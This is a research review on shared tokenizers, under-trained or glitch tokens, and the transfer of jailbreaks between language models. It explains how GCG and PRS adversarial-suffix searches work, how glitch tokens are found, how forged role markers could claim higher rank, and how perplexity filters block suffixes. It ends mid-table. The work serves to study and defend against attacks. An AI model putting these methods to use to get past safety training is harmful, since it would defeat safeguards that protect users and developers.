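# Shared tokenizers and the transfer of attacks between language models

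## What does a tokenizer do, and why do many models share one?

A large language model is a program that, given any stretch of text, computes how likely each possible next piece is. It operates on numbered units called tokens, rather than on letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, replaces each token with its number, and turns the model's output numbers back into text. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take in or put out. In most models from 2025 and 2026, that list has between 100,000 and 262,000 entries.

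Developers rarely make a new tokenizer for every model. The small and large versions of a model nearly always share one, and many developers adopt a vocabulary that another company has published. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get around that training with prompts known as jailbreaks. A jailbreak built against one model sometimes works on another. Researchers have suggested that the two models may split the text in the same way, or that they may have learned to represent it in similar ways.

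### From a sentence to vectors

A typical tokenizer splits the sentence "The key is in the house." into seven tokens, one for each word, including any space before it, and one for the full stop. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the numbers, or token IDs, of the most frequent tokens in three vocabularies, and four of these seven tokens are among them.

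| Token | Llama 3 (Meta) | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| " is" | 374 | 374 | 349 |
| " in" | 304 | 304 | 297 |
| " the" | 279 | 279 | 272 |
| "." | 13 | 13 | 28723 |

Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 agree on all four IDs, and Mistral agrees with them on none. In Mistral's vocabulary, 304 stands for " and", so a sequence of IDs is meaningless without the vocabulary it came from. Llama and Qwen don't agree on every token (" that" is 430 in one and 429 in the other), and this partial agreement suggests that their vocabularies were developed from the same earlier one.

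Each ID is a row number in a large table inside the model. The row holds a vector, the token's embedding, whose values the model learns during training. Two models with the same tokenizer therefore use the same row number for each token, but each learns its own values for the row. In OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the vocabulary has 201,088 entries and each vector has 2,880 numbers, so the table holds about 579 million numbers, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A second table of the same shape, at the other end of the model, turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Together the tables contain the 1.16 billion parameters that OpenAI reports for this part of the model. The figure is the same for both models, although one has about 117 billion parameters in all and the other 21 billion.

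### Building a vocabulary by hand

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text so that a translation system could handle words that were not in its training data. BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance.

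Their toy example has the words "low" (5 occurrences), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). If we leave out the marker they add to the end of each word, the starting vocabulary is the ten letters in these words. The pair e–s appears in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pair s–t also occurs 9 times, w–e occurs 8 times, and l–o and o–w occur 7 times each.

1. Merge e and s into "es". (The tie with s–t goes to the pair that came up first.)
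2. Recount. The pair es–t has 9, and w–e has dropped to 2, because the "e" in "newest" that followed the "w" is now part of "es". Merge into "est".
3. Recount. The pair l–o leads with 7, again in a tie. Merge into "lo".
4. The pair lo–w has 7. Merge into "low".

The vocabulary now has fourteen entries. To encode "lowest", which is not one of the four words, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The letters l-o-w-e-s-t become l-o-w-es-t, then l-o-w-est, then lo-w-est, and finally low-est, which is two tokens, both learned from other words.

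The units "es" and "lo" stay in the vocabulary even though none of the four words needs them any more. Leftovers like these are one source of the under-trained tokens that *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found in real models. Under-trained tokens are vocabulary entries that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data. "Lowest" can also be spelled low-es-t, and a model would accept those three IDs, but the tokenizer never splits the word that way. The split it does produce is called the canonical tokenization.

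Many real tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so they can encode any text. Most first cut the text at spaces and punctuation, so "New York" cannot become a single token however common it is (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026, *TokSuite*). The resulting tokens compress text. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) measured an average of 4.35 bytes per token on English text and 3.84 on Chinese for Qwen3.8-27B.

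### Frozen before the model exists

The merging procedure doesn't involve the language model. Developers train the tokenizer first, usually on a smaller body of text, then freeze it and train the model on whatever data they have collected for the model. Land and Bartolo trace the under-trained tokens to differences between these two sets of text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text, it gets a vocabulary entry, but if it hardly appears in the model's training text, its embedding stays close to its initial value.

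Freezing the vocabulary also explains much of the sharing. Once a model has learned a vector for row 279, giving that row to a different string would attach the meaning of " the" to something else. Anyone who trains an existing model further therefore keeps its tokenizer unless they have a strong reason not to. Cutting entries is easier than changing them. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model for phones that keeps about 64,000 of the 151,000 entries in Qwen3's vocabulary. Its developers kept the frequent tokens, and wanted to avoid the instability of starting with a new tokenizer. *One Byte, One Token* deletes every merged token from the Qwen vocabulary, keeping only the bytes and the special symbols. This made text sequences about four times as long, and the model performed poorly on them until it had more training.

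Those special symbols, or special tokens, are entries reserved for marking structure, such as the start of a message, the end of a turn or the beginning of the model's private reasoning. A chat model needs them because it receives a whole conversation as one long sequence, laid out by a rule called a chat template. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only these markers separate the developer's instructions from the user's request or from the contents of a retrieved e-mail; the same machinery processes all of it. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank instructions by role, in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The ranking depends on the role labels being genuine, so a user who could forge a marker could in principle claim a higher rank.

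### Who shares a vocabulary with whom

Models in the same family share tokenizers most closely. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models in five sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, that all use one tokenizer. The base and chat versions share it too, differing only in which control tokens they use: base models finish with an end-of-text token and chat models with an end-of-turn token. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters share one vocabulary, and that Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models from 1 to 90 billion share another.

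Some open models share tokenizers with closed ones. Google DeepMind took Gemma 4's tokenizer from Gemini, its closed flagship, and OpenAI built the gpt-oss tokenizer by adding chat markers to the one used by GPT-4o and o4-mini. An attacker can often use the open model's tokenizer to see how such a closed model splits a text. *The African Language Tax* (2026) classes the tokenizers of both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as unreleased, since Google and Anthropic offer only a service that counts tokens. Given the Gemma report, that seems too strict for Gemini, at least for the 2025 generation the report refers to, but the lack of a released tokenizer is a real obstacle for anyone attacking Claude.

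Developers also borrow tokenizers from one another. The makers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, compared several existing tokenizers and chose Tekken, from Mistral-Nemo. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they chose it because the number of tokens needed for equivalent text varied less between languages than with its nearest rival, Gemma 2's tokenizer, and because it was smaller. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also names Tekken, and a benchmark in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) found the tokenizer of the Indian model Sarvam-M structurally identical to it. Other developers base their vocabulary on an existing one. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that both Llama 3 and OLMo 2 did this with the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Altıntaş and colleagues think developers often treat the tokenizer as an afterthought and simply use an existing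 one.

| Vocabulary | Entries, about | Models that use it or a modified copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 262,000 | Gemini; Gemma 4, all sizes |
| o200k (OpenAI) | 200,000 | GPT-4o; o4-mini; gpt-oss-120b and 20b |
| Qwen | 151,000 | Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3; MNN-Pocket-0.3B (cut to 64,000) |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 131,000 | Mistral-Nemo; Apertus; Sarvam-M; Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, all sizes |
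| GPT-2 | 50,000 | GPT-2; OPT (Meta); GPT-J; Phi-2 (Microsoft) |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | GPT-NeoX-20B; Pythia; MPT; the first OLMo |

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher" model. If it trains on them as plain text, the student keeps its own tokenizer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained a Qwen model on a Llama model's answers this way. The student came to resemble its teacher internally but still split text as Qwen does. A model can therefore share a tokenizer with one family of models and resemble another because of its training.

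### Attacks and their transfer

In work on transfer, the source is the model against which someone builds an attack, and the target is another model on which they then try it. The attack transfers if it succeeds on the target too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps this apart from transfer within one model, where an attack built for one harmful request also works for other requests. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which for a given attack is

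attack success rate = (prompts on which the attack succeeded) / (prompts tried).

Studies define a successful attack differently, so a 40% success rate under one definition is not comparable with 40% under another. Some studies count any answer that is not a refusal. Angell and colleagues draw ten answers per prompt, have another language model score each from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it is, and count a success if the best answer scores at least 0.5. Hofer and colleagues, who attack models that operate e-mail and bank accounts, check whether the model carried out the unauthorised action.

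Many of the attacks in this literature are adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a request. They often look like gibberish to a human reader. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG starts with an arbitrary suffix and changes it to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It uses the model's gradients to estimate, for every position in the suffix, how much swapping in each vocabulary entry would raise that likelihood. It then tests a batch of the promising swaps, keeps the best, and repeats.

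The attacker therefore searches only sequences of tokens from one particular vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The gradient at each position in the suffix is a list with one number per vocabulary entry. If two models share a tokenizer, the attacker can add their lists and search for a suffix that works on both, as Zou and colleagues did with two sizes of Vicuna, a chat model descended from Llama. If the vocabularies differ, the lists have different lengths and their entries correspond to different strings, so adding them makes no sense.

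However, the target normally receives text, which its own tokenizer splits afresh. This can spoil an attack even on the source model. In the toy vocabulary above, a search might settle on low-es-t, which is written out as "lowest" and then split into low-est. Hofer and colleagues had their program discard any candidate whose tokens changed when it was written out and split again.

According to the shared-token explanation, attacks transfer mainly because a target with the source's vocabulary receives exactly the token IDs that the search selected, including odd and rare ones. A target with a different vocabulary receives a different sequence, usually of a different length. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) argues that tokenizer alignment plays a critical role. Its suffixes, which make a model reason at needless length, had more effect on the reasoning model QwQ when the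 source was Qwen than when it was Llama. But QwQ is a Qwen model and has much more in common with the source than a vocabulary.

In the shared-representation explanation, attacks transfer because models process text similarly after tokenizing it. Angell and colleagues hypothesise that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents its input after many layers of processing, and that models which place the same prompts near one another have the same flaws. If so, attacks should transfer better between models with more similar internal representations, whatever their tokenizers. Zou and colleagues found early support for this when their suffixes from the Vicuna models worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in about 34% of cases, although the GPT models split text into different tokens than Vicuna does. They suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers might be the reason. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4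 are old, however, and the GCG attacks that Hofer and colleagues built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

Both explanations could account for some transfer. Attacks that transfer between two sizes of Gemma or Qwen cannot show which explanation is responsible, because the models share both their tokenizer and most of their training. Pairs like Apertus and Mistral-Nemo, which share a vocabulary but were trained separately, are more useful, as are models with the same training but different vocabularies. Altıntaş and colleagues built fourteen models of the second kind, with the same architecture, starting values and data sources, to study how tokenizers affect robustness to misspellings and similar changes. However, these models were trained on different amounts of text. Each was trained on the same number of tokens, about 100 billion, which came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text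 for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

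## Which tokens are under-trained, and do models of different sizes share them?

In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published blog posts about strings that made OpenAI's language models of the time behave strangely. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is a single token in the GPT-2 vocabulary, including its leading space. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model with this vocabulary, output "Distribute" when asked to repeat the string. garak, a program that scans language models for known weaknesses, includes a list of these early examples and checks whether a model can repeat them.

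People call such strings glitch tokens. The term refers to tokens that make a model misbehave, for instance by failing to repeat them, while "under-trained" refers to a token's history in training. The two properties often occur together, but published counts for nearly the same model differ by a factor of forty depending on which one the researchers measured.

### Where the unused entries come from

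Land and Bartolo examined 24 open models and found under-trained tokens in all of them. Some come from text that was prominent only in the tokenizer's training data. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for programming code, published that data, so Land and Bartolo could trace entries to their sources. Several long tokens came from a single document that illustrated the maximum length of variable names in Java by repeating Latin filler text. Several Swiss German tokens came from one file of solutions to a word game. BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so one repetitive file can create a vocabulary entry.

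Other entries are left over from merging, like "es" in the toy vocabulary above. GPT-2's vocabulary has both " TheNitromeFan", a username, and the fragment " TheNitrome". Whenever the full name occurs, the tokenizer merges the fragment into it, so the model almost never sees the fragment on its own. Because the merge rules cause this rarity, a developer would have to train on unusual text to remove it.

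Something similar happens below the character level. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for each of 128 basic characters, including unaccented Latin letters, digits, the space and common punctuation. It uses two to four bytes for any other character, so a tokenizer that merges bytes can create entries for incomplete characters. Many vocabularies also include the byte values from 245 to 255, which never occur in valid UTF-8.

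Finally, developers add entries by hand, often as spare slots for later use. Jamba, a model from AI21, has 1,542 special tokens that its developers never trained. Some additions are mistakes. Cohere's Command R models contain more than 1,400 emoji entries that their tokenizer never produces. Land and Bartolo call such entries unreachable and find them by turning each token into text, tokenizing that text, and checking whether the same ID comes back. Someone who can send a model only text can't make it receive an unreachable token.

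### How rarity shows in the weights

During training, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction error on a batch of text. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. The embedding of a token v enters the calculation only where v occurs in the batch, so

gradient for v's input row = sum of the error gradients at the positions where v occurs.

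If v doesn't occur, the sum has no terms and the gradient is zero. A token that is absent from all the training data therefore keeps its random starting vector, unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks weights by a small fraction at every step. With a constant learning rate η and decay strength λ,

length of the row after T steps = starting length × (1 − ηλ)^T.

For example, with η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, an unused row shrinks to about 5% of its starting length.

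The output table, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, behaves differently. At each position the model produces a final vector h. The score of token v is the dot product of h with v's output row, and a function called softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability the model gave to v, then under the usual training loss the gradient for v's output row is

- (p − 1)h, if v is the correct next token;
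- p·h, if it is not.

The optimiser moves each row against its gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards h and every other row moves away from h. A token that never occurs is never the correct one, so every step pushes its row away from the current h. The pushes weaken as p approaches zero, but by then the rows of all the unused tokens have drifted in roughly the same direction, away from the model's average final vector.

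Land and Bartolo turn these two effects into two indicators. In most of the models they studied, the input and output tables are separate, and a short input row marks a suspect token. In the other models one table serves both purposes. The output gradient then changes even the unused rows at every step, so length is a poor guide, and they use direction instead. They take some tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as the spare slots, and average their output rows to get a reference vector r. For any other token with output row u, they compute

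distance = 1 − (u · r) / (|u| |r|),

which is close to zero if u points the same way as r.

Both indicators depend on details of training that developers often don't document. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay applied only to the rows in use at each step, so unused rows are short but not close to zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, and only the output indicators work for it. Markers that occur only in the input, such as the beginning-of-text marker, have a normal input row and an output row that looks untrained.

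### What Land and Bartolo found

An indicator ranks the vocabulary but gives no cut-off between trained and under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo therefore took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, leaving out unreachable tokens and incomplete characters, and tested those candidates on the model with three prompts that make repetition very easy. One prompt contains about twenty examples of a device echoing the same string. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% under all three prompts.

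Because the training data of OLMo v1.7 is public, Land and Bartolo could compare their indicators directly with how often each token occurred in it. The two correlated strongly across the whole range of frequencies. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Of these, 175 were among the 993 candidates from the top 2%, so testing only those candidates missed about 8% on this model.

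| Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium 49; GPT-2 XL 67; Phi-2 103; GPT-J 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX-20B 10; Pythia 6.7B 14; OLMo v1.7 178 |
| Llama 2 | 7B 20; 70B 32 |
| Llama 3 | 8B 556; 70B 462 |
| Qwen1.5 | 32B 2,450; 72B Chat 2,047 |
| Gemma (first generation) | 2B 3,161; 7B 800 |
| Command R | 35B 306; 104B 75 |

Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary is under-trained. The GPT-NeoX row is the most informative because its three models have nearly the same vocabulary but very different counts. GPT-NeoX-20B and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. OLMo reuses the tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has more than ten times as many under-trained tokens. The GPT-2 row shows the same pattern. Land and Bartolo confirmed that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse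 GPT-2's vocabulary, but could not confirm it in GPT-2 itself.

### Searching by behaviour

Li and colleagues identified glitch tokens by behaviour. They asked seven models to repeat each vocabulary entry, spell it out with hyphens, and count its characters. If a model failed any of these tasks, they counted the token as a glitch token. Across three vocabularies with 182,517 entries in total, they found 7,895 glitch tokens. These tended to lie close together in the embedding space, as the gradient argument predicts for under-trained tokens.

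Their search method, GlitchHunter, uses this clustering. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters, and tests a 5% sample from each. It then discards the clusters whose samples contain no glitch tokens and repeats the process on the rest until there are no more clusters to discard. Across eight models, it processed about a quarter as many tokens as testing every entry would, and it found 63% of the glitch tokens on average. More than 99% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens under the three-task definition.

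Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for uncertainty instead. Their program asks the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of its next prediction:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over all entries v in the vocabulary. H is zero if the model is certain of its next token and large if it spreads its probability over many. Computing H for every entry would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner estimates it from the gradient. If a token with embedding e has entropy H(e), then for a nearby token with embedding e′

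H(e′) ≈ H(e) + ∇H(e) · (e′ − e).

The estimate is reliable only at short distances, so the program considers just the 32 nearest neighbours of its current token. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and moves to whichever has the highest true entropy.

Wu and colleagues compared the three methods on ten models by counting the glitch tokens among the first 1,000 that each method proposed. GlitchMiner averaged 612, Land and Bartolo's indicators 554, and GlitchHunter 41. GlitchMiner's lead over the indicators was modest, and on Llama-3.1-8B the indicators found more, 664 to GlitchMiner's 568. GlitchMiner started each run from the token with the shortest embedding, although random starting points did about as well. Because it searches for tokens that produce high entropy, it can miss those for which the model confidently outputs the wrong word.

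GlitchHunter's poor result is far below its reported precision of more than 99%. Li and colleagues had reported that every token it flagged on Llama-2-7B-chat was a glitch token, but in Wu and colleagues' comparison on the same model, only 61 of its first 1,000 were. Much of the difference probably comes from the test. Wu and colleagues counted a token only if the model failed to repeat it under three different prompts, and they ignored spelling and counting.

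### From half a percent to a fifth of the vocabulary

The most recent counts are also the highest. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on repeating, spelling and counting the characters in every entry of their vocabularies. The prompts came from GlitchQuiz, a test that several of the same researchers introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). The last two columns give the share of entries that each model failed.

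| Model | Vocabulary | Fails to repeat | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 12.38% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.42% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.75% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 7.4% | 14.20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 7.0% | 12.50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.86% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.20% |
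| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 8.6% | 15.80% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 19.50% |

For Llama-3.1-8B this means 22,026 glitch tokens, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained ones in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary. It's very unlikely that training got forty times worse between the two versions. The definitions differ in at least three ways:

- Land and Bartolo tested only 2,540 candidates in that model, so they could not have found more than about 2% of the vocabulary.
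- Their prompts help the model as much as possible, and a token counts only if its probability stays below 1% throughout. Tang and colleagues take a single answer to a plain instruction and require an exact match. Land and Bartolo had noticed that models often drop a token's leading space, and an exact match would treat that as a failure.
- Spelling and counting are hard for a language model even when a token is common, because the model receives one number and has to have learned which letters it stands for.

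The third difference matters most for the question of under-training. In the ten models, between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting task. Tang and colleagues argue that the failures must belong to particular tokens, because each model counts correctly for at least 80% of its vocabulary. That may be true, but a model may miscount the letters of a long or strange token even if it was common in training. More directly, Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens, under their similar definition, made up more than 2% of all the tokens in three widely used collections of instructions and conversations, so they cannot all be rare. The definition also counts some refusals, as when GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word.

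The repetition failures are harder to dismiss. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, and on average 82% of the tokens that had failed repetition then passed. So in most cases the model could handle the string but had trouble with that particular token. This doesn't show that these tokens are untrained, since a token can occur often enough to have a usable embedding and still be hard to reproduce on request.

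### Small and large models with one vocabulary

Nobody appears to have published how far the lists overlap for the Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6 pairs. Tang and colleagues report only how many tokens each model failed, but those totals limit how large the overlap can be. Llama-3.1-70B failed 15,878 tokens and the 8B model failed 22,026, so the larger model passes at least 6,148 tokens that the smaller one fails, and the two can share at most 72% of the smaller model's list. The same calculation gives at most 75% for Gemma 4. For Qwen3.6, it gives at most 88% of the 35B-A3B model's list. That model has more parameters in total than the 27B model but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

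The gap between the models in each pair depends heavily on the task. Llama-3.1-70B has 28% fewer glitch tokens than the 8B model under the three-task definition, but only 14% fewer when repetition is the only test. For Gemma 4 the difference falls from 25% to 7%, and for Qwen3.6 from 12% to 6%. The stronger model's advantage is therefore mostly in spelling and counting, which are general skills. The number of tokens a model can't repeat changes much less with size, as we would expect if these failures came largely from the shared vocabulary and similar training data. However, models with similar totals could still fail on different tokens.

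Li and colleagues measured overlap on older models. Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat shared 1,070 glitch tokens, which they report as a similarity of 33.56%. Their other figures imply that the two models had about 2,300 and 2,200 glitch tokens, so a little under half of each model's glitch tokens were also glitch tokens in the other. Two random selections of those sizes from the 32,000 entries in the Llama-2 vocabulary would have only about 160 in common. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also share a vocabulary, had 1,827 glitch tokens in common, a similarity of 65.04%.

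Sharing is thus well above chance but far from complete, at least under the three-task definition. The overlap among severely under-trained tokens may be higher, because spelling and counting errors add noise to the lists. Someone could check this using the detailed report Land and Bartolo published for each model, but their paper gives only totals and examples. The totals rule out a complete match for some pairs. At least 2,361 of the 3,161 tokens they confirmed in Gemma 2B are not among the 800 in Gemma 7B. Larger models don't always have fewer confirmed tokens, since the counts rise with size for GPT-2 and Llama 2.

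The tokenizer determines which strings are tokens, and its merge rules make some of those tokens rare in almost any text. The training data determines how often the others occur. Two sizes of one model usually share a tokenizer and training data, so largely the same tokens should be rare in both. What each model does with a rare token depends on its own initial weights, training and capacity. For example, when GPT-3.5 misspelled a glitch token, 47% of its errors were small slips, compared with 26% for GPT-4, which more often produced random characters. An attacker who finds a rare token in a small model has a good candidate for the larger one, but can't assume it will have the same effect there.

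### Closed models

Candidate under-trained tokens also carry over between different developers' models. Llama 3, Qwen and StableLM2 all build on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Land and Bartolo could try under-trained tokens from the open models on the closed ones. They asked each model to reformat a list of supposed passwords and copy every entry exactly. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings. Some candidates from the published Claude 2 tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to have a different tokenizer.

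Those models are now several generations old. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one source for each. For GPT-6, the source is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Models can fall into such loops for many reasons, so a loop alone doesn't show that a particular token caused it.

The source for Claude Opus 5 describes a different problem. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, found that a few ordinary words followed by a dash led the model to write what looked like other people's prompts. Hruss thinks the model treats the message as unfinished and continues it, as a base model would. Commenters had mixed success reproducing this, though one succeeded in about 70% of attempts. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things, whose author sent Opus 5 punctuation 649 times, describes a similar effect from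 a divider made of hyphens and gives the same suspected cause. Both effects look like confusion about where the user's turn ends. The words and hyphens involved are unlikely to be under-trained.

Of the sources that Tang and colleagues cite, only the one for GPT-5, Finke's *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), concerns vocabulary entries. Finke examined the embeddings of the open gpt-oss models and counted about 936 tokens with very short embeddings. That is roughly 0.5% of the vocabulary, in line with Land and Bartolo's results for older models. GPT-6 and Opus 5 may well have glitch tokens too, but the cited evidence doesn't establish this.

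### What a vocabulary reveals about its training data

Finke mainly wanted to know what OpenAI had trained its models on, and he concluded that GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites. Vocabularies help with this kind of inference because an unusual string gets an entry only if it was frequent in the tokenizer's training text. GPT-4o's vocabulary contains phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. Gemma's contains the words for "stock photos" in several languages. In the vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese model, some English words begin with a stray "n", probably because its developers mishandled the code for a new line.

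Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, turned this into a statistical test of whether a tokenizer's training text included a particular dataset. In their simplified model, a string enters the vocabulary if its total count reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000. A string that occurs 50,000 times elsewhere gets an entry with or without the dataset, so its presence is uninformative. A string that occurs 300 times elsewhere and 800 times in the dataset gets an entry only if the dataset was included. The best evidence therefore comes from entries that are rare elsewhere but common in the dataset.

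To find out which entries are rare in general, they trained 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers on similar text. They then split the dataset with the target tokenizer, measured how much of it fell on rare entries, and compared this with the results from tokenizers trained without the dataset. Their test was more accurate overall than the best earlier one, which needed 96 comparison tokenizers, but it did worse in some settings that allow very few false alarms. Removing the rarest entries from a vocabulary weakened the signal but didn't eliminate it, because the removal changes how the dataset splits.

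A test like this gives evidence only about the tokenizer's training text. Learning about the model's own training text requires examining its embeddings or behaviour. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-4o mishandled several of the advertising phrases, which suggests that OpenAI had removed most such text before training the model. Finke instead inferred from embeddings that seem well trained that the corresponding text was probably present. A commenter on his post objected that the length of an embedding reflects many things besides frequency, and that the argument about short embeddings assumes separate input and output tables and a certain kind of weight decay. The gpt-oss models do have separate tables, but we can only guess how OpenAI applied weight decay to them. Their short embeddings are therefore good evidence that the tokens were rare, but not proof.

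## Do attacks depend on rare tokens?

A search like GCG can pick any token in the vocabulary, including tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Models learn to refuse from examples that are mostly readable text, so the search may be finding input that this training didn't cover. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) took roughly this view. Its gradient-guided search found gibberish prompts that made models produce particular texts, and harmful texts were no harder to produce this way than harmless ones. This suggested that safety training had little effect on such input.

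The rare-token hypothesis applies the idea to transfer and has two parts:

1. Searches for adversarial suffixes succeed by steering a model into combinations of tokens that it has hardly seen.
2. Models trained on similar text lack experience of the same combinations, so a suffix that works on one often works on another.

"Combinations" could mean that a suffix contains rare tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", whose embeddings are poorly trained, or that it puts common tokens in an order that almost never occurs, as in "of cup tea hot". A target with a different tokenizer would split a rare token's string into other pieces, but an unusual word order would still be unusual. A shared vocabulary should therefore matter a lot for transfer if attacks depend on rare tokens, and much less if they depend on rare sequences.

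### Scoring rarity with pairs of tokens

The most detailed evidence comes from Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They split about a trillion tokens of public text with the Llama 2 tokenizer and counted how often each token follows each other token. With standard add-one smoothing, which treats every possible pair as if it had occurred once more than it did, the probability of token b after token a is

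P(b after a) = (count of the pair a–b + 1) / (count of a + 32,000),

where 32,000 is the size of the vocabulary. The rarity score of a stretch of text, its perplexity, is the geometric mean of 1/P over its pairs. Here are two harmless phrases made of the same four words, with invented counts and each word treated as one token.

| Pair | Count of first token | Count of pair | 1/P, about |
|---|---|---|---|
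| cup–of | 10 million | 2.5 million | 4 |
| of–hot | 20 billion | 2 million | 10,000 |
| hot–tea | 50 million | 500,000 | 100 |
| of–cup | 20 billion | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| cup–tea | 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| tea–hot | 30 million | 3,000 | 10,000 |

For "cup of hot tea", the first three rows multiply to about 4 million, and the cube root gives a score of about 159. For "of cup tea hot", the last three rows multiply to about 10¹⁴, and the score is about 46,000. If "tea–hot" had never occurred, its 1/P would be about 30 million and the score would rise to about 670,000.

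Boreiko and colleagues compute the score over every run of eight tokens, which contains seven adjacent pairs. They set a limit of 38,276, and 99.9% of the ordinary runs they tested score below it. A prompt passes only if all its runs score below the limit.

The score measures rare sequences much better than rare tokens. 1/P is at most the count of the first token plus 32,000, so a run made entirely of tokens that never occur in the corpus would score exactly 32,000 and pass. Suffixes from one unrestricted attack on Llama-2-7B had a median score of about 12 million, so the geometric mean of the token counts in a typical high-scoring run must be at least 12 million. An average vocabulary entry occurs about 31 million times in a trillion tokens. These suffixes were therefore mostly fairly ordinary tokens in pairs that hardly ever occur, and can't have consisted mainly of under-trained tokens.

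### What remains when the rarest pairs are forbidden

That attack was prompt-based random search (PRS), which puts the harmful request and a 25-token suffix into a long hand-written template. It changes suffix tokens at random and keeps the changes that help. When Boreiko and colleagues applied the limit to finished attacks, PRS's success rate fell to 0% on all ten models they tested, and GCG's to at most 3%. Nearly all the successful suffixes had contained very rare pairs.

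They then applied the limit during the search. GCG could make only swaps that kept the prompt under the limit. PRS had the same restriction and also had to draw its replacements from the 100,000 most likely pairs. The table gives success rates on 300 harmful requests, as scored by a fine-tuned Llama 2 model.

| Model | GCG, any pairs | GCG, under the limit | PRS, any pairs | PRS, under the limit |
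|---|---|---|---|---|
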